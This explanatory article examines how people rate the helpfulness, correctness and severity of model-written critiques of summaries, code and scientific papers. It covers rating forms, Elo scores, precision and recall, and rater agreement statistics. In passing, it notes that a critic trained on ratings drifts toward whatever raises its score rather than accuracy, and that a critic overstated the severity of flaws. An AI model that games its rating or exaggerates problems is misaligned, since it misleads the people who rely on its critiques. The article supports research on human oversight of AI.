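# How people rate the helpfulness of model-written critiques, and where the ratings go wrong

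## What a critique is and why people rate it

A critique points out one or more flaws in a piece of work. Language models now write critiques of summaries, programs, essays and scientific papers, and people rate whether each critique is worth having, whether the flaws it describes exist, and how much those flaws matter. Developers use the ratings to compare models, to choose which critiques readers see, and to train models to write better ones.

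*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. In a story, a quiet king does every job himself and takes the narrator adventuring, and near the end the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve". A summary of the setting places the story in a medieval kingdom. A critique of that summary reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The critique is judged helpful, and a corrected summary puts the kingdom in Minecraft.

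The *answer* is the work being criticized, here the summary. The *critic* is the model or person who writes the critique. A *complaint* is one claim that the answer has a flaw. The Minecraft critique contains one complaint, and many critiques contain several. The *rater* is the person who judges the critique.

### Finding a flaw and checking one

People want critiques because they miss flaws on their own. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and had other people list everything wrong with them. Readers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for readers who also saw eight model-written critiques. The task wasn't hard, since judging one of these summaries takes a person about ten minutes at most.

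McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran their critic, CriticGPT, on ChatGPT training data that one rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but the first raters had clearly missed many flaws. Peer reviewers miss flaws too. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers, and human checkers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it flagged in a sample of 60 papers.

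The case for using critiques assumes that checking a complaint takes less work than finding the flaw unaided. To find the flaw in the Minecraft summary, a reader has to notice a detail in the passage and then see that the summary lacks it. A reader who already has the complaint only needs to look for the word. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about programs, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one. They compare this to the conjecture in complexity theory that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The value of human ratings depends on this assumption, because a rater who cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one can only score how the critique reads.

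In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 32 people, who worked on multiple-choice exam questions at different levels. At the lowest level, they answered the question themselves. At the next, they read and assessed two other people's answers before giving their own. At the level above that, they also read and assessed two critiques of those answers. Accuracy on high-school mathematics rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, with about fifteen minutes spent at each level. It also rose with each level on the four other exams.

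Some of that rise comes from pooling, because a person who judges two critiques can see four earlier attempts at the question. Wen and colleagues therefore compared judging critiques with a majority vote among people who had only answered the question, at equal total effort. The vote reached 82% in mathematics, which reduces the advantage of judging critiques from 24 points to 9. On a civil service exam, the advantage over the vote was about 2 points.

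The gain was smaller with model-written critiques than with those human-written ones. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% when they assessed answers from a large Qwen model, 70% when they assessed the model's critiques of those answers, and 66% when they assessed critiques of those critiques. Nearly all the benefit came from seeing the model's answers.

For model-written critiques, better support for the assumption comes from a study of scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate complaints about 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some complaints came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three language models. About 26% of the models' complaints were ones that no human reviewer of the paper had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of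 these correct. So specialists will endorse complaints that their colleagues did not make. The study could check whether those endorsements were right only by asking a second specialist.

The assumption also looks doubtful for some tasks. Saunders and colleagues concede that evaluation is not always easier than generation. To judge a criticism of a climate change plan, for example, a rater may need an economic forecast that is as hard to make as the plan. They add that raters may be unable to tell a misleading criticism of a good answer from a valid criticism of a bad one. McAleese and colleagues worry that raters will struggle with obscure claims. They also gave people twenty minutes to pick the correct solution to a hard programming problem from two options, without running the code. Model-written critiques did not help significantly. The researchers attribute this to the critic's failure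 to find the bugs, which left raters with no valid criticism to recognise.

### What the ratings are for

One use of these ratings is to measure how good a critic is. The simplest measure is the share of its critiques that raters call helpful. Saunders and colleagues used this measure in 2022 and found that larger models wrote better critiques than smaller ones, but that people wrote better critiques than any of the models. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported that raters comparing critiques of code with naturally occurring errors preferred CriticGPT's to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons. Surveys are a looser measure. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave its submissions model-written reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found the model-written reviews useful, while 49.4%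 agreed that these reviews had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

Ratings also decide which critiques people see. A model can write dozens of critiques of the same answer, more than any reader wants. Saunders and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of earlier judgements to predict whether a rater would call a critique helpful. They then used the predicted probability to sort critiques that nobody had rated yet, before showing them to people.

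The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare several outputs of a model. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted scores. This is a standard way to train chat assistants, and McAleese and colleagues used it to train CriticGPT on ratings of critiques. A critic trained this way drifts towards whatever raises its score, which may be accuracy or something else that raters reward.

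### Helpfulness, correctness and severity

*Correctness* is whether the flaw a complaint describes is really there. *Severity* is how much a real flaw matters to the quality of the answer. *Helpfulness* is a rater's judgement that a critique is valid and worth having. Correctness and severity concern the answer, and a rater can be wrong about either. Helpfulness also depends on what somebody wants the critique for. A *false complaint* describes a flaw that does not exist, and a *nitpick* describes a real flaw that is too minor to matter.

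A complaint can be correct but minor. In the sample that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the human checkers called 86 of the 263 real mistakes substantive, meaning that the mistake might change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The others were things like wrong cross-references and slips of notation. A critic that is correct more often can also raise less significant complaints. Kim and colleagues found that 92% of the complaints from each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three models. But the models' correct complaints were more significant on average, scoring 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human reviewer's. The models could raise at most five complaints per paper and the people had no limit, which may explain part of this difference, since a limit encourages reviewers to leave out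 minor complaints.

A correct complaint can still be unhelpful if the problem is too minor to justify the time spent reading about it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI critic that reviews code for working programmers. They point out that a true remark about style can be worse than no remark, such as when it flags a typo in a comment in somebody's private research notebook.

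McAleese and colleagues pose a case in which these notions conflict. They ask which of two critiques of a buggy program is better. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other misses the serious bug and makes two quibbles, both true.

Trębacz and colleagues offer a formula for the worth of a single complaint, and it helps here:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

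Suppose, using invented numbers, that fixing the serious bug saves 100 minutes, fixing a quibble saves 2, checking any complaint takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. After checking time, the real bug report saves 95 minutes and the false claim wastes 25, so the critique that contains both saves 70 minutes overall. The critique with two quibbles loses 6 minutes. But if the false alarm wastes two hours instead of 20 minutes, because somebody rewrites code that worked, the first critique loses 30 minutes and becomes the worse of the two.

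Which critique is better depends on what the rater is asked to judge. Suppose one critique contains only accurate quibbles, while another identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim. Raters will pick the first if asked which is free of false claims, and the second if asked which identifies the serious bug. To give a single overall score, they have to weigh accuracy against finding the bug, and two careful raters may do that differently without either having misread anything. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked their raters separate questions as well as the overall one.

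### Precision and recall

Two standard measures of a critic's accuracy are *precision*, the share of its complaints that are real, and *recall*, the share of the real flaws that it finds. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in the 60 papers, and 263 were real, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them on average. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports a lower precision for automated code review. Human annotators judged that 91 of 150 comments, or 60.7%, identified real issues.

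Recall is much harder to measure than precision. To measure precision, a rater checks each complaint in the critique, which people are supposed to be good at. To measure recall, someone has to find the flaws that the critic missed, unaided. The *CodeReviewBench* annotators judged only the comments they were shown and did not review the code independently, so their judgements don't provide a complete list of flaws to measure recall against. Planting flaws avoids this problem, because a rater can check whether the critique mentions a flaw known beforehand, called a *reference flaw*. However, planted flaws may not resemble the ones that occur naturally.

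Precision and recall give every complaint equal weight, which can be badly misleading, as the two-critique case shows. If the program has exactly three flaws, the serious bug and the two quibbles, the critique with the serious bug has a precision of one half and a recall of one third. The critique with the quibbles scores higher on both, with perfect precision and a recall of two thirds, even though it misses the only flaw that matters. If only severe flaws count as real, the critique with the serious bug keeps its precision of one half and has perfect recall, while the other scores zero on both. The same choice changes the published figures. If only substantive mistakes count, the precision of the Bianchi checker drops from 83% to 27%, even on papers selected because the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake in each.

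A critic that makes more complaints will usually find more of the real flaws, but it will also raise more false or trivial ones. The right balance depends on whether someone has to read the complaints. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in the critic they gave to programmers, because programmers stop reading a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks they use while training a code-writing model, they prefer higher recall, even with more false alarms, since those don't waste anyone's time.

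### What counts as a bias

A rating is biased when some feature of a critique raises it without making the critique more accurate or useful. Careless errors largely cancel with enough raters, because a tired rater scores some critiques too high and others too low. Bias shifts ratings in the same direction every time, so adding raters only makes the wrong average more precise. A reward model fitted to the ratings will reproduce the bias, and a critic trained against that model will produce more of the feature. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects which critique a rater prefers, and that preference rates may therefore overstate how good a model is.

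A preference for a feature such as length isn't always a bias. Longer critiques might get higher ratings because they contain more real complaints. To show a bias, a researcher has to hold the substance of the critique fixed and vary the feature, or measure accuracy separately and check whether more accurate critiques get higher ratings. Researchers have done some of this work on peer reviews written by people, but their results may not always hold for model-written critiques.

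If raters score the Minecraft critique higher after we add two sentences that repeat its point in grander language, that is a bias. A higher score is justified if the added sentences quote the line where the narrator thanks Minecraft Steve, because a rater can then check the complaint in a few seconds.

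## What raters are asked

The rating form limits what a rater can record. If the form has a single box marked "helpful", a rater who thinks a complaint is true but petty must either tick it or leave it empty. If the box is empty, anyone who reads the data later cannot tell whether the rater thought the complaint was petty or false. The main forms differ in whether the rater judges a whole critique or a single complaint, and whether the rater scores each critique on its own or against others.

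### Helpful, yes or no

Saunders and colleagues used the simplest form of rating for model-written critiques of summaries. The rater saw a passage, several questions about it, and one model-written answer to each question. Each answer came with 8 to 16 critiques, and the rater marked each critique as helpful or not. The researchers defined helpful as "valid and helpful". They had told the people who wrote the training examples to keep unrelated issues separate, so most of the critiques should contain only one complaint. They had also told these writers to avoid broad remarks such as "This answer could be better".

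This one mark covers both whether a criticism is valid and whether it is useful. A "no" can mean that the flaw does not exist, or that it exists but is too small to mention. It can also depend more on the answer than on the critic, because the researchers made the model criticise every answer, including perfect ones, where any complaint is false. When they compared their model's critiques with those of people and other models, they therefore used only answers in which people had found a flaw. A "yes" is just as imprecise, since a complaint about a vague phrase gets the same mark as one showing that the summary has the plot backwards.

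On some tasks, every valid critique counts as helpful. Saunders and colleagues also tested their models on artificial problems such as adding two six-digit numbers, where the critique has to name a wrong digit and give the right one. A short program can check that. Summaries are harder to judge because they leave out most of the passage on purpose. The rater has to confirm that a detail is missing and then decide whether the summary should have included it.

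To check that the critic was not too nit-picky, the researchers sometimes asked raters to also mark unambiguously helpful critiques as "clearly helpful". The number of critiques marked helpful but not clearly helpful is an estimate of the number of nitpicks, but only a rough one, because a rater might also withhold the stricter mark from a serious complaint that was hard to verify.

The form then let raters report flaws that the critic had missed. If none of the critiques was helpful, raters said whether any helpful critique of the answer was possible. If some were helpful, raters said whether they had a substantively different and better one. In either case they could write a new critique. To do so, they still had to find a flaw unaided, after reading up to sixteen suggestions about where to look. Raters also ranked the helpful critiques, but the researchers never used the rankings.

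### How severe, and what kind of flaw

People who wrote critiques for Saunders and colleagues gave each one a severity level of minor, medium, major or critical. The researchers intended each level to be about twice as severe as the one before, so one critical flaw is about as bad as eight minor ones. When severities are added up, the weights can change which critic scores higher. If one critic reports a single critical flaw and another reports five minor ones, weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give the first critic 8 points and the second 5. An analyst who numbers the levels from 1 to 4 would give the first critic only 4 points, and the second would score higher.

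Severity data are less complete for model-written critiques, because raters gave a severity level only some of the time, and only after marking a critique helpful. A false complaint about a critical error therefore gets the same "no" as a false complaint about a typo, although the first could lead someone to rewrite a good answer.

Each critique of a summary could also have a category. "Coverage" meant that the summary left out relevant information, "accuracy" that it contained something wrong, and "coherence" that it was confusing or badly written. "Other" was for any other flaw. These categories can overlap. The Minecraft complaint is about coverage because the summary fails to mention the video game, but it could also be about accuracy, since a reader could say that the summary gets the setting wrong.

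The category affects how a rater checks a complaint. For an accuracy complaint, the rater compares a statement in the summary with the passage. For a coverage complaint, the rater finds the missing detail in the passage and judges whether it matters for the question. For some of the data, the researchers had critique writers highlight the evidence, in the passage for coverage complaints and in the summary for accuracy and coherence complaints.

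### Four critiques side by side

McAleese and colleagues showed raters four critiques of the same code at once, without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one. The raters answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question about the critique | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the reference bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
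| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | problems are missing | all problems are there |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | the worst | the best |

On the first five questions, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so for most of them the scale measures how certain the rater is rather than quantity. A 7 for fake problems means the rater is sure there is at least one. A critique with one invented bug gets the same score as a critique with six, so nobody can work out a critic's precision from this form. On the conciseness question, raters will probably choose 4 both when they think the critique is of middling length and when they have no idea.

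The question about the reference bug is the easiest to answer, because the rater can see a description of the bug on the screen. Raters also agree more on this question than on the others. If the code contains several planted bugs, the rater answers the question for each one.

The question about comprehensiveness, whether a critique missed any problems, is much harder to answer because, as with measuring recall, the rater has to know about problems the critique left out. Seeing four critiques together helps. If the third reports a crash that the first doesn't mention, the rater can check the code and mark the first one down. But if all four miss the same bug, they will all look comprehensive unless the rater spots it.

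For the overall rating, McAleese and colleagues told raters to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoid nitpicks. Being comprehensive conflicts with being concise, because covering more problems takes more words. The researchers describe the overall rating as subjective, and it covers style and general usefulness as well as the qualities rated in the other questions. So a rater who prefers the better-written of two equally accurate critiques is following the researchers' intent. This matters because they trained their reward model to predict the overall rating.

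A critique can also exaggerate a real flaw, and the form has no question about that. McAleese and colleagues include a critique in which CriticGPT correctly reports an insecure check on file paths, then warns that opening the file in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities. The researchers acknowledge that it overstates the severity of issues like this one. Raters could call the warning a nitpick because the point is minor, a fake problem because the danger isn't real, or neither.

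The researchers also had raters explain their scores in writing. A more experienced person reviewed a random sample of the work, 14% of tasks for the median rater.

### Forms for whole peer reviews

Peer reviews are longer than most critiques of code, and they contain praise and summary as well as complaints. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), people rated the human-written reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They gave each review an overall score from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("exceptional"), using a form that briefly described each level. A 3 meant the review had a serious flaw in one aspect or offered limited insight. A 4 meant it was acceptable but nothing in it stood out. A 7 meant it was excellent and either helped the authors improve the paper in a non-trivial way or supplied a unique piece of information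 crucial to the decision.

The form lists "a short and dismissive review" as one example of a score of 1. A rater who marks a review down for being short is therefore partly following the form, so it is harder to say how much length should affect the score.

Raters also rated their agreement with four statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree): the review shows an adequate understanding of the paper, covers all the required aspects, supports its evaluations well, and gives constructive feedback. None of these is about correctness alone. The guidance for "well supported" requires objective arguments to be correct, but it also covers whether subjective opinions come with reasons, so a low score could mean that the review contains a false complaint or that it gives an opinion without a reason.

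"Constructive" is just as mixed, since it covers politeness and lack of bias as well as suggestions the authors can act on. A rude review that explains how to fix an experiment could get the same middling score as a polite one that suggests nothing.

The statement about coverage is also weaker than the OpenAI question about missed problems. Under the guidance, a review has good coverage if it comments adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer can write something sensible on each of these and still miss an error that invalidates the main result.

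Raters got no rule for combining the four criteria into an overall score. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the single rule that best predicted the overall scores, considering only rules in which a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall score. The best rule was still off by about 0.45 points on average, so raters who give a review the same four scores may differ on how good it is.

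*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a survey that used the same statements for model-written and human-written reviews. Authors, reviewers and senior committee members rated their agreement with each one from −2 to 2. The statements fell into four groups: overall impressions, emphasis, technical accuracy, and suggestions for the research and writing. The researchers compared the two kinds of review on nine criteria, including thoroughness, finding technical errors, and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered.

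Three of the nine AAAI-26 criteria concern faults: overemphasising minor issues, containing technical errors, and making wrong or unhelpful suggestions. All four NeurIPS statements were favourable, so if raters tend to agree with whatever they read, every review will score too high. At AAAI-26 the same tendency would raise the scores for faults as well as for strengths. The three criteria also let raters report false complaints separately, although strong agreement that a review contains errors could mean that it has many errors, that one is serious, or that the rater is very sure.

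The survey's criterion for minor issues also differs from the nitpick question in the OpenAI form. Suppose a review makes thirty complaints and one of them is trivial. A rater using the OpenAI form should give it a 7 for nitpicks, because it contains at least one. An AAAI-26 respondent could reasonably disagree that the review overemphasises minor issues. The OpenAI question penalises long critiques more, since each additional complaint could be a nitpick.

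The AAAI-26 respondents also knew which review came from a model, because the conference had labelled it. Their answers can therefore reflect their opinion of AI reviewing in general as well as of the review in front of them. Some statements applied only to the model-written reviews, such as whether the model had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and whether its review had changed the reviewer's evaluation of the paper. The second measures an effect on the reader, so a correct review that repeats what the reader already believed would score badly on it.

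### One complaint at a time

A score for a whole review can't show which complaint led to it, so Kim and colleagues had scientists judge each complaint separately, in both human-written and model-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The scientists answered three questions in a fixed order.

The scientist first decided whether the complaint was correct. If it was, the scientist scored its significance from 0 to 2. A 2 meant that addressing the complaint would meaningfully improve the paper, a 1 meant that the complaint was marginal, such as one about a typo or a point of style, and a 0 meant that the review would be better without it. If the score was 1 or 2, the scientist then judged whether the complaint came with sufficient evidence.

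In one example, a model wrote that a method for simulating molecules had no safeguard against a numerical failure at its central step. It quoted the paper, the authors' code and the manual of the software they used. A scientist rating this critique would first judge whether the safeguard is missing. If it is, the scientist would then judge how much the omission matters, and finally whether the three quotations are enough to show that the safeguard is missing.

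If the scientist judges a complaint incorrect, they do not rate its significance or evidence. This makes sense because a flaw that does not exist has no significance, but it means the data do not show how persuasive a false complaint looked. A false complaint with three well-chosen quotations is recorded the same way as one with none.

"Incorrect" could also include unclear complaints about real flaws, because a complaint had to be both true and clearly stated to count as correct.

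The fixed order leaves fewer ratings for the later questions. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the complaints. The study could compare their significance scores for only 743 of these, and their judgements of the evidence for only 583.

Only correct complaints get a significance score, which also affects the averages. A reviewer who makes ten complaints, nine of them false and one very important, would have a perfect average significance of 2. To avoid rewarding this, Kim and colleagues also calculate the share of all complaints, including false ones, that are "fully positive", meaning correct, significant at the highest level, and sufficiently supported. The same reviewer would score at most 10% on this measure.

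So that raters could score each complaint separately, the researchers split the human-written reviews by hand, using bullet points, words like "First" and "Second", and paragraph breaks. The models produced separate complaints from the start, each with a main claim followed by quotations and comments. A typical human complaint might be two sentences long with no quotation, so the question about evidence may favour the models. Some human comments are also hard to judge as correct or incorrect, such as a question to the authors about whether they would recommend a particular family of quantum chemistry methods.

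The three questions also leave out whether a paper's authors can do anything about the problem. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review-writing system called GoodPoint, whose developers count feedback as constructive only if it is both valid and actionable. They determine this from authors' responses to reviews instead of from a rating form. A complaint that a clinical trial enrolled too few patients could be correct, significant and well evidenced, but not actionable if the trial ended years ago.

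Judging complaints one by one also misses qualities of the whole review, such as which problems it missed, whether it repeats itself, and whether it puts the most important problem first. Kim and colleagues therefore asked the scientists, after they had rated the complaints, to pick the best and worst human reviewer of the paper and say which models had matched or exceeded each. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, or about 4.3 hours for each paper that a scientist rated.

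### Scores and comparisons

Ratings on the NeurIPS form are absolute, so a rater can give a review a 5 without looking at any other review, whereas the overall question in the OpenAI form is comparative and raters need to see all four critiques before they can answer it.

Absolute scores are easy to interpret, but some raters are more generous than others. Goldberg and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

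score = quality of the review + leniency of the rater + remainder

The remainder is specific to this rater's opinion of this review. When one rater scores two reviews, the leniency is the same in both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it. When different raters score them, their leniency can differ, and the worse review may get the higher score because its rater was more lenient.

The NeurIPS ratings of human-written reviews let us estimate how much noise is removed by having the same person score both reviews in a comparison. For raters with no connection to the paper, and with the variance in quality set to 1, Goldberg and colleagues' estimates imply a variance of about 0.44 for leniency and 1.47 for everything else. If two different raters score the reviews, the noise in the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 × (0.44 + 1.47), or 3.82. If one rater scores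 both, leniency cancels out and the variance is 2 × 1.47, or 2.94. Using one rater is therefore worthwhile, but it removes only about 23% of the noise.

McAleese and colleagues give a similar reason for comparing model-written critiques side by side: people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. They turn the scores on every question, including the absolute ones, into comparisons. If one critique gets a 1 for comprehensiveness and another gets a 2, the second wins. This discards the size of the difference, so a win by 2 to 1 counts the same as one by 7 to 1. It also discards whether the scores were high or low. The overall quality score doesn't show how good the critiques are either, because the best of four gets a 7 even if all four are useless.

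To summarise many comparisons, the researchers use Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Each critic gets a rating R, and the ratings predict how often raters will prefer critic A to critic B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has a rating of 1100 and B has 1000. The exponent is (1000 − 1100)/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The probability is 1/1.56, or 64%. If the ratings are equal, the probability is 50%. The probability depends only on the gap between the ratings, so adding 500 points to both doesn't change it. A computer finds the ratings that best fit the observed preferences, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss.

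The formula can also convert preference rates into Elo gaps. Raters preferred CriticGPT to paid human reviewers 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, which corresponds to a gap of about 90 points. On code with planted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to more than 240 points. The Elo gap between the same critics can therefore be much larger on one set of answers than on another.

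Elo scores can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then raters should prefer A to C 76% of the time. But this assumes that a single number can describe how good a critic is. Elo scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle, as they would if raters preferred A to B because A finds more bugs, B to C because B invents fewer, and C to A because C is briefer.

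### The same two critiques on different forms

The table gives scores for the two critiques of the buggy program on three of these forms. One critique reports a serious bug and makes a false claim, and the other makes two true quibbles. We apply the yes-or-no form and the form from the *Nature* study to each complaint separately. We assume that the serious bug is the reference bug, that the program has no other severe problems, that both critiques give enough evidence for their true complaints, and that the rater makes no mistakes.

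| Form and question | Serious bug and a false claim | Two true quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: helpful | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Yes or no: clearly helpful | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Side by side: reference bug included | 7 | 1 |
| Side by side: no severe problem missed | 7 | 1 |
| Side by side: at least one nitpick | 1 | 7 |
| Side by side: at least one fake problem | 7 | 1 |
| *Nature* study: correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
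| *Nature* study: average significance | 2 | 1 |
| *Nature* study: fully positive | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

On the yes-or-no form, the quibbles win two to one if the rater counts a true quibble as helpful. On the side-by-side form, the critique with the serious bug probably gets the higher overall rating. It breaks one instruction because part of it is inaccurate, while the other critique breaks two because it isn't comprehensive and consists of nitpicks. But the researchers didn't tell raters how to weigh these instructions, so a rater who cares most about accuracy could still prefer the quibbles.

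The ranking can also change within a single form. The quibbles rank higher if the rater marks what is helpful, but lower if the rater marks what is clearly helpful. In the *Nature* study's form, they score higher on correctness but lower on significance and the fully positive count. If they were so trivial that the program's author would be better off not reading them, their significance would fall from 1 to 0, but they would still be 100% correct.

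## How far raters agree

Two people who fill in the same form about the same critique often give different answers. How often they differ depends on the question and on how researchers count agreement.

### Measuring agreement

A common measure for comparisons is *pairwise agreement*. Two raters who have scored the same two critiques agree if both score the same one higher, and disagree if each scores a different one higher. Raters who scored at random would agree 50% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues used this measure on ratings of human-written peer reviews and left ties out. McAleese and colleagues used it on critiques of code and broke ties at random, which pulls the figure towards 50%.

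For a question with fixed answers, such as whether a complaint is correct, the simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer. This rate can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the other. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, pairs of scientists independently judged 340 complaints written by language models and gave the same verdict on 87.6% of them. The counts below are derived from the published figures and assume that the 42 split verdicts fell evenly in both directions.

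| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist: correct | 273 | 21 | 294 |
| First scientist: incorrect | 21 | 25 | 46 |
| Total | 294 | 46 | 340 |

Each scientist calls 86.5% of the complaints correct. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "correct" 74.8% of the time and both would say "incorrect" 1.8% of the time, so they would agree on 76.6% of complaints by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

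kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.876 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* has the same two reference points and also works with more than two raters or with missing ratings. On scales with several levels, *weighted* versions of kappa penalise large differences more than small ones.

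For complaints written by human reviewers, raw agreement in the same study was almost as high, at 84.7%, but kappa was only 0.12. Both scientists rejected 11 of these 568 complaints, and they disagreed about 87. When one scientist called a complaint incorrect, the other agreed 20% of the time if a human had written it and 54% of the time if a model had. These two percentages are calculated from the published counts and are based on only 11 and 25 joint rejections. Still, specialists seem to agree much more about which model-written complaints are false than about which human-written ones are, perhaps because each model-written complaint came with a stated main point and quotations to check.

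Kim and colleagues prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which assumes that raters rarely agree by chance when one answer dominates. For the model-written complaints, chance agreement is 23.4% under AC1 instead of 76.6%, and the coefficient is 0.84, which they call "almost perfect". AC1 is useful for judging how often a second opinion would change a verdict, but less useful for finding the false complaints. At least one scientist rejected 67 of the 340 complaints, and the other scientist accepted 42 of those.

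### With and without a reference bug

McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed significantly more about whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than about the other questions, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was lowest on ordinary low-rated answers from ChatGPT's training data, where raters had no bug description to go by. It was significantly higher on code where people had inserted a bug and written a description of it.

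A description of the bug gives both raters the same thing to look for. Suppose one critique says a program never closes a file, and another says it crashes on an empty list. A rater who knows a lot about file handling may prefer the first, while a rater who tries an empty list may prefer the second. If both raters read on the form that the program crashes on an empty list, they will probably both choose the second critique.

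The description may not explain all of the improvement. The inserted bugs were also more severe, on average, than the naturally occurring bugs that raters had caught before, and a severe bug makes it easier to choose between a critique that finds it and one that doesn't. Some of the low-rated answers may have had no clear bug. A cleaner test would give two groups of raters the same code and critiques, and show the description to only one group.

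A reference bug can also make raters agree for a poor reason. If a critique misses the reference bug but finds another that is just as serious, two raters who look mainly for the reference bug will both mark the critique down.

Low agreement between raters can make critics trained on their ratings worse. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that the inconsistent comparisons produced a worse reward model.

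### How much one rating is worth

In the NeurIPS 2022 study of human-written peer reviews, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews from 7,740 people, enough to estimate how much a single rating can be trusted. Pairs of raters disagreed about which of two reviews was better 28% to 32% of the time, on the overall score and on each of the four criteria. These rates exclude ties, which made up 29% of comparisons on the overall score. Breaking those ties at random, as McAleese and colleagues did, would reduce agreement from about 70% to about 64%.

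Reviews appear to be about as hard to rank as papers. When reviewers ranked papers submitted to NeurIPS 2016, they disagreed 25% to 30% of the time. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers by contribution disagreed 32% of the time.

Goldberg and colleagues' model, in which a score is the sum of the review's quality, the rater's leniency and a remainder, makes it possible to put a number on the worth of one rating. For raters with no connection to the paper, the variance of leniency is 0.441 times the variance of quality, and the variance of the remainder is 1.467 times as large. The *reliability* of a single rating is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality:

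1 / (1 + 0.441 + 1.467) = 0.34

So only about a third of the variation between single scores reflects differences between the reviews. Averaging several ratings helps, because leniency and the remainder partly cancel. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters per review | Reliability of the average |
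|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.81 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, therefore takes eight raters. If the same people rate every review, differences in leniency cancel out and six are enough. Reviews in the study averaged 2.5 ratings each. Goldberg and colleagues don't report these reliabilities, which are all calculated from their estimates.

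The model can be checked against the disagreement rates, which the researchers calculated separately. If the variation follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, two people who compare the same two reviews should choose the same one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = 1 / (1 + 1.467) = 0.41

This comes to 63%, very close to the 64% obtained by breaking the ties at random.

A reliability of 0.34 is also typical of peer review itself. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how far reviewers agree about the same manuscript, and found this value for the mean intraclass correlation, which measures the reliability of a single judgement. Those reviewers were judging papers, not critiques, but people seem to agree about as little when they rate reviews as when they review papers.

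### Why raters disagree

Some raters are harsher than others. In the NeurIPS data, leniency accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores from raters with no connection to the paper. A typical rater is about half a point more generous or more severe than average on the seven-point scale. Leniency varies more among authors who rate the reviews of their own papers. Its variance there is 0.780 times the variance in quality.

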